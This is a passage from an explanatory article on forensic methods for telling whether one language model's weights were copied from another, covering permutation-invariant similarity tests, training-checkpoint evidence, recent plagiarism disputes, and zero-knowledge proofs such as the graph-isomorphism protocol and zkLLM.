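Ko's company, Sionic AI, came to the same conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It explained that the shared average can dominate the score, and that a figure like 0.99 can't be interpreted without knowing what other pairs of models score. The shuffle test described earlier would also have caught the mistake. If a high score comes only from the shared average, it hardly changes when one list's entries are put in random order, so it can't be evidence that particular coordinates correspond. The accusation didn't rely on neuron order, but checking it would have helped the defence.

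Upstage also had to explain some reused code. According to Digital Today, the company had taken parts of its inference code from an open-source Hugging Face codebase under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it corrected the licence notice. The dispute was over within days, and Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, reports that it ended with a public apology and technical verification.

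### Who copied whom?

Even a perfect match is symmetric, so it can't show which model is the copy. Zhang states this limit of MDIR and says the answer has to come from other evidence, especially dates. For Pangu, Zhang relies on Qwen2.5-14B having come out about nine months earlier.

A difference in size doesn't show which model was derived from the other. If a small model's coordinates all appear in a larger one, someone may have pruned the large model or expanded the small one. Zhang treats these as the same mathematical problem with the models' roles exchanged.

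Release dates can mislead when the original was never public. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues recount that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it was an internal model that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked. If a rival had released those weights as its own work, the publication dates would have suggested that the rival's model was the original.

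An owner can prevent this by publishing the dated digest described earlier before giving anyone else access. The digest proves that the owner had those exact weights by that date, but not that the owner made them. Training records can help show who did. A developer who trained a model can usually produce versions saved during training, starting from random weights. The examiner can compare each of these with the other party's finished model. If the suspect descends from the original, even its earliest saved version will match the finished original, whereas the original's early versions will gradually become more similar to its final weights. Someone could forge such records, but they would have to be consistent with the logs, the data and each other.

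Failing to produce records is also informative. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that Sharma asked Aljadery, who wrote the Llama3-V code, for the training code and proof of originality but got no response. The bamboo characters also pointed to Llama3-V as the copy, because only the MiniCPM team had the data needed to learn them.

### Innocent reasons for a match

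Two models can match because both descend from a third. The simplest check is to measure each model's cosine similarity to the possible ancestor. If the two models' similarity to each other is clearly higher than the product of those two similarities, they probably also share changes made after the ancestor.

A match may also be legal, and a weight comparison can't show whether somebody had permission. When Yoon and colleagues tested their statistic on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which NVIDIA openly developed from Meta's Llama 3.1, the two models' curves were almost identical. Qwen2.5-14B has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell it if they keep the required notices. If Pangu does descend from it, the complaint would be about missing attribution and a false account of how Huawei trained the model, not about the reuse itself.

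Reordered neurons don't prove that someone tried to hide copying. Training never moves neurons, but there are now good reasons to reorder them deliberately. Attackers can hide malicious code in the weights of a downloadable model, and some methods depend on where the weights are stored. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, recommend randomly permuting the weights as a defence. They moved every weight in a language model by combining a permutation of the residual stream with separate ones inside each layer, while earlier defences had moved less than two thirds. This affected the model's performance less than quantisation does at levels that users consider nearly lossless.

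A company that follows this advice and later republishes a downloaded model will release a relabelled copy even though it has nothing to hide. Wood and Stringer also mention that other researchers have used these symmetries to watermark models. An owner could, for example, reorder the neurons differently for each early customer, so that the order in a leaked file would identify the customer.

It therefore matters whether the suspect's developer can explain the reordering. A security team that routinely permutes weights will have software and logs that show this, and will have permuted its other models in the same way. If a company says it trained a model from scratch, but reordering the neurons makes its weights match someone else's model, malware protection is not a good enough explanation, because it would explain the order of the weights but not the match.

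### Comparing models that neither side will publish

When both models are private, the easiest solution is an examiner whom both sides trust. Zhang ran all the MDIR tests on one PC within an hour, so the examiner wouldn't need much computing power. The first step uses only the embedding tables, which in Qwen2.5-14B contain about 780 million numbers, or 5% of the model. The parties could start by showing the examiner just these tables on an offline machine, and hand over more weights only if the result is unclear.

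The examiner also has to check that the files belong to the models in dispute. One way is to load the full model, give it a set of prompts and compare its token probabilities with those from the company's public service. None of the three disputes seems to have involved a neutral examination of this kind. KoreaTechDesk describes the closest, an on-site verification meeting in Seoul that Upstage's chief executive attended.

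If the parties don't trust anyone, they can exchange digests of their sorted weights. This recognises only exact relabelled copies, and a dishonest party could send the digest of some other model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle remove both limits.

Graph isomorphism was one of the first problems with such a proof, which Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson presented in 1986. Suppose that everyone can see two graphs, G₀ and G₁, and that the prover knows a relabelling π that turns G₀ into G₁. The prover wants to show that π exists without revealing it:

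1. The prover chooses a random relabelling σ, applies it to G₀ and sends the resulting graph H to the verifier.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a relabelling that turns either G₀ or G₁ into H.
3. If the verifier asked about G₀, the prover sends σ. If the verifier asked about G₁, the prover sends the relabelling that first undoes π and then applies σ.
4. The verifier applies the answer to the chosen graph and checks that the result is H.
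5. They repeat all this with a new σ each time.

If G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, H can be isomorphic to at most one of them, so a cheating prover has at least a one-half chance of failing each round. The chance of passing all 20 rounds is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

The verifier learns nothing about π because in each round it sees only a randomly relabelled copy of one of the graphs and the relabelling used. It could have produced such a pair alone by choosing a graph and relabelling it at random. Seeing both answers for the same H would reveal π, so the prover must choose a new σ in every round.

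This protocol works for networks if their weights are treated as edge labels. For the digit recogniser, with 669,706 weights and biases, 20 rounds would require sending about 54 megabytes. But both networks, including their weights, have to be public, and the protocol hides only the pairing of their neurons, which anyone could find by sorting.

In a real dispute, the weights are the secret. More general zero-knowledge proofs can handle this by using a commitment, such as a digest, which fixes the weights without revealing them. Suppose an owner has published the digest of a private model and believes a downloadable model is an altered copy. The owner could prove the statement "I know weights with this digest and a pairing of their neurons with the public model's neurons, and the pairing's score is above this threshold." The owner can search for the pairing outside the proof. If the threshold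 already allows for all n! pairings, as MDIR's does, it doesn't matter how the owner found this one, so the proof only has to check the digest, the pairing and the score.

No published system appears to do this for a large language model, but researchers have built related ones. ZKROWNN, which Nojan Sheybani and colleagues presented in 2023, lets an owner prove that a network contains their watermark without revealing the watermark. The verifier's check takes less than a second. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang built zkLLM, which proves that an answer came from a language model with committed weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing a proof took just under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. With such a system, a company couldn't easily commit to one model and serve another, because the verifier could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen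 answers.

Proving how a model was trained takes much more computation. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, a system that proves each step of training. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, proving one step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. At that speed, a training run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and that network is more than a thousand times smaller than Qwen2.5-14B. Newer systems are probably faster, but a company accused of copying would still find it far easier to show its training records to an examiner.
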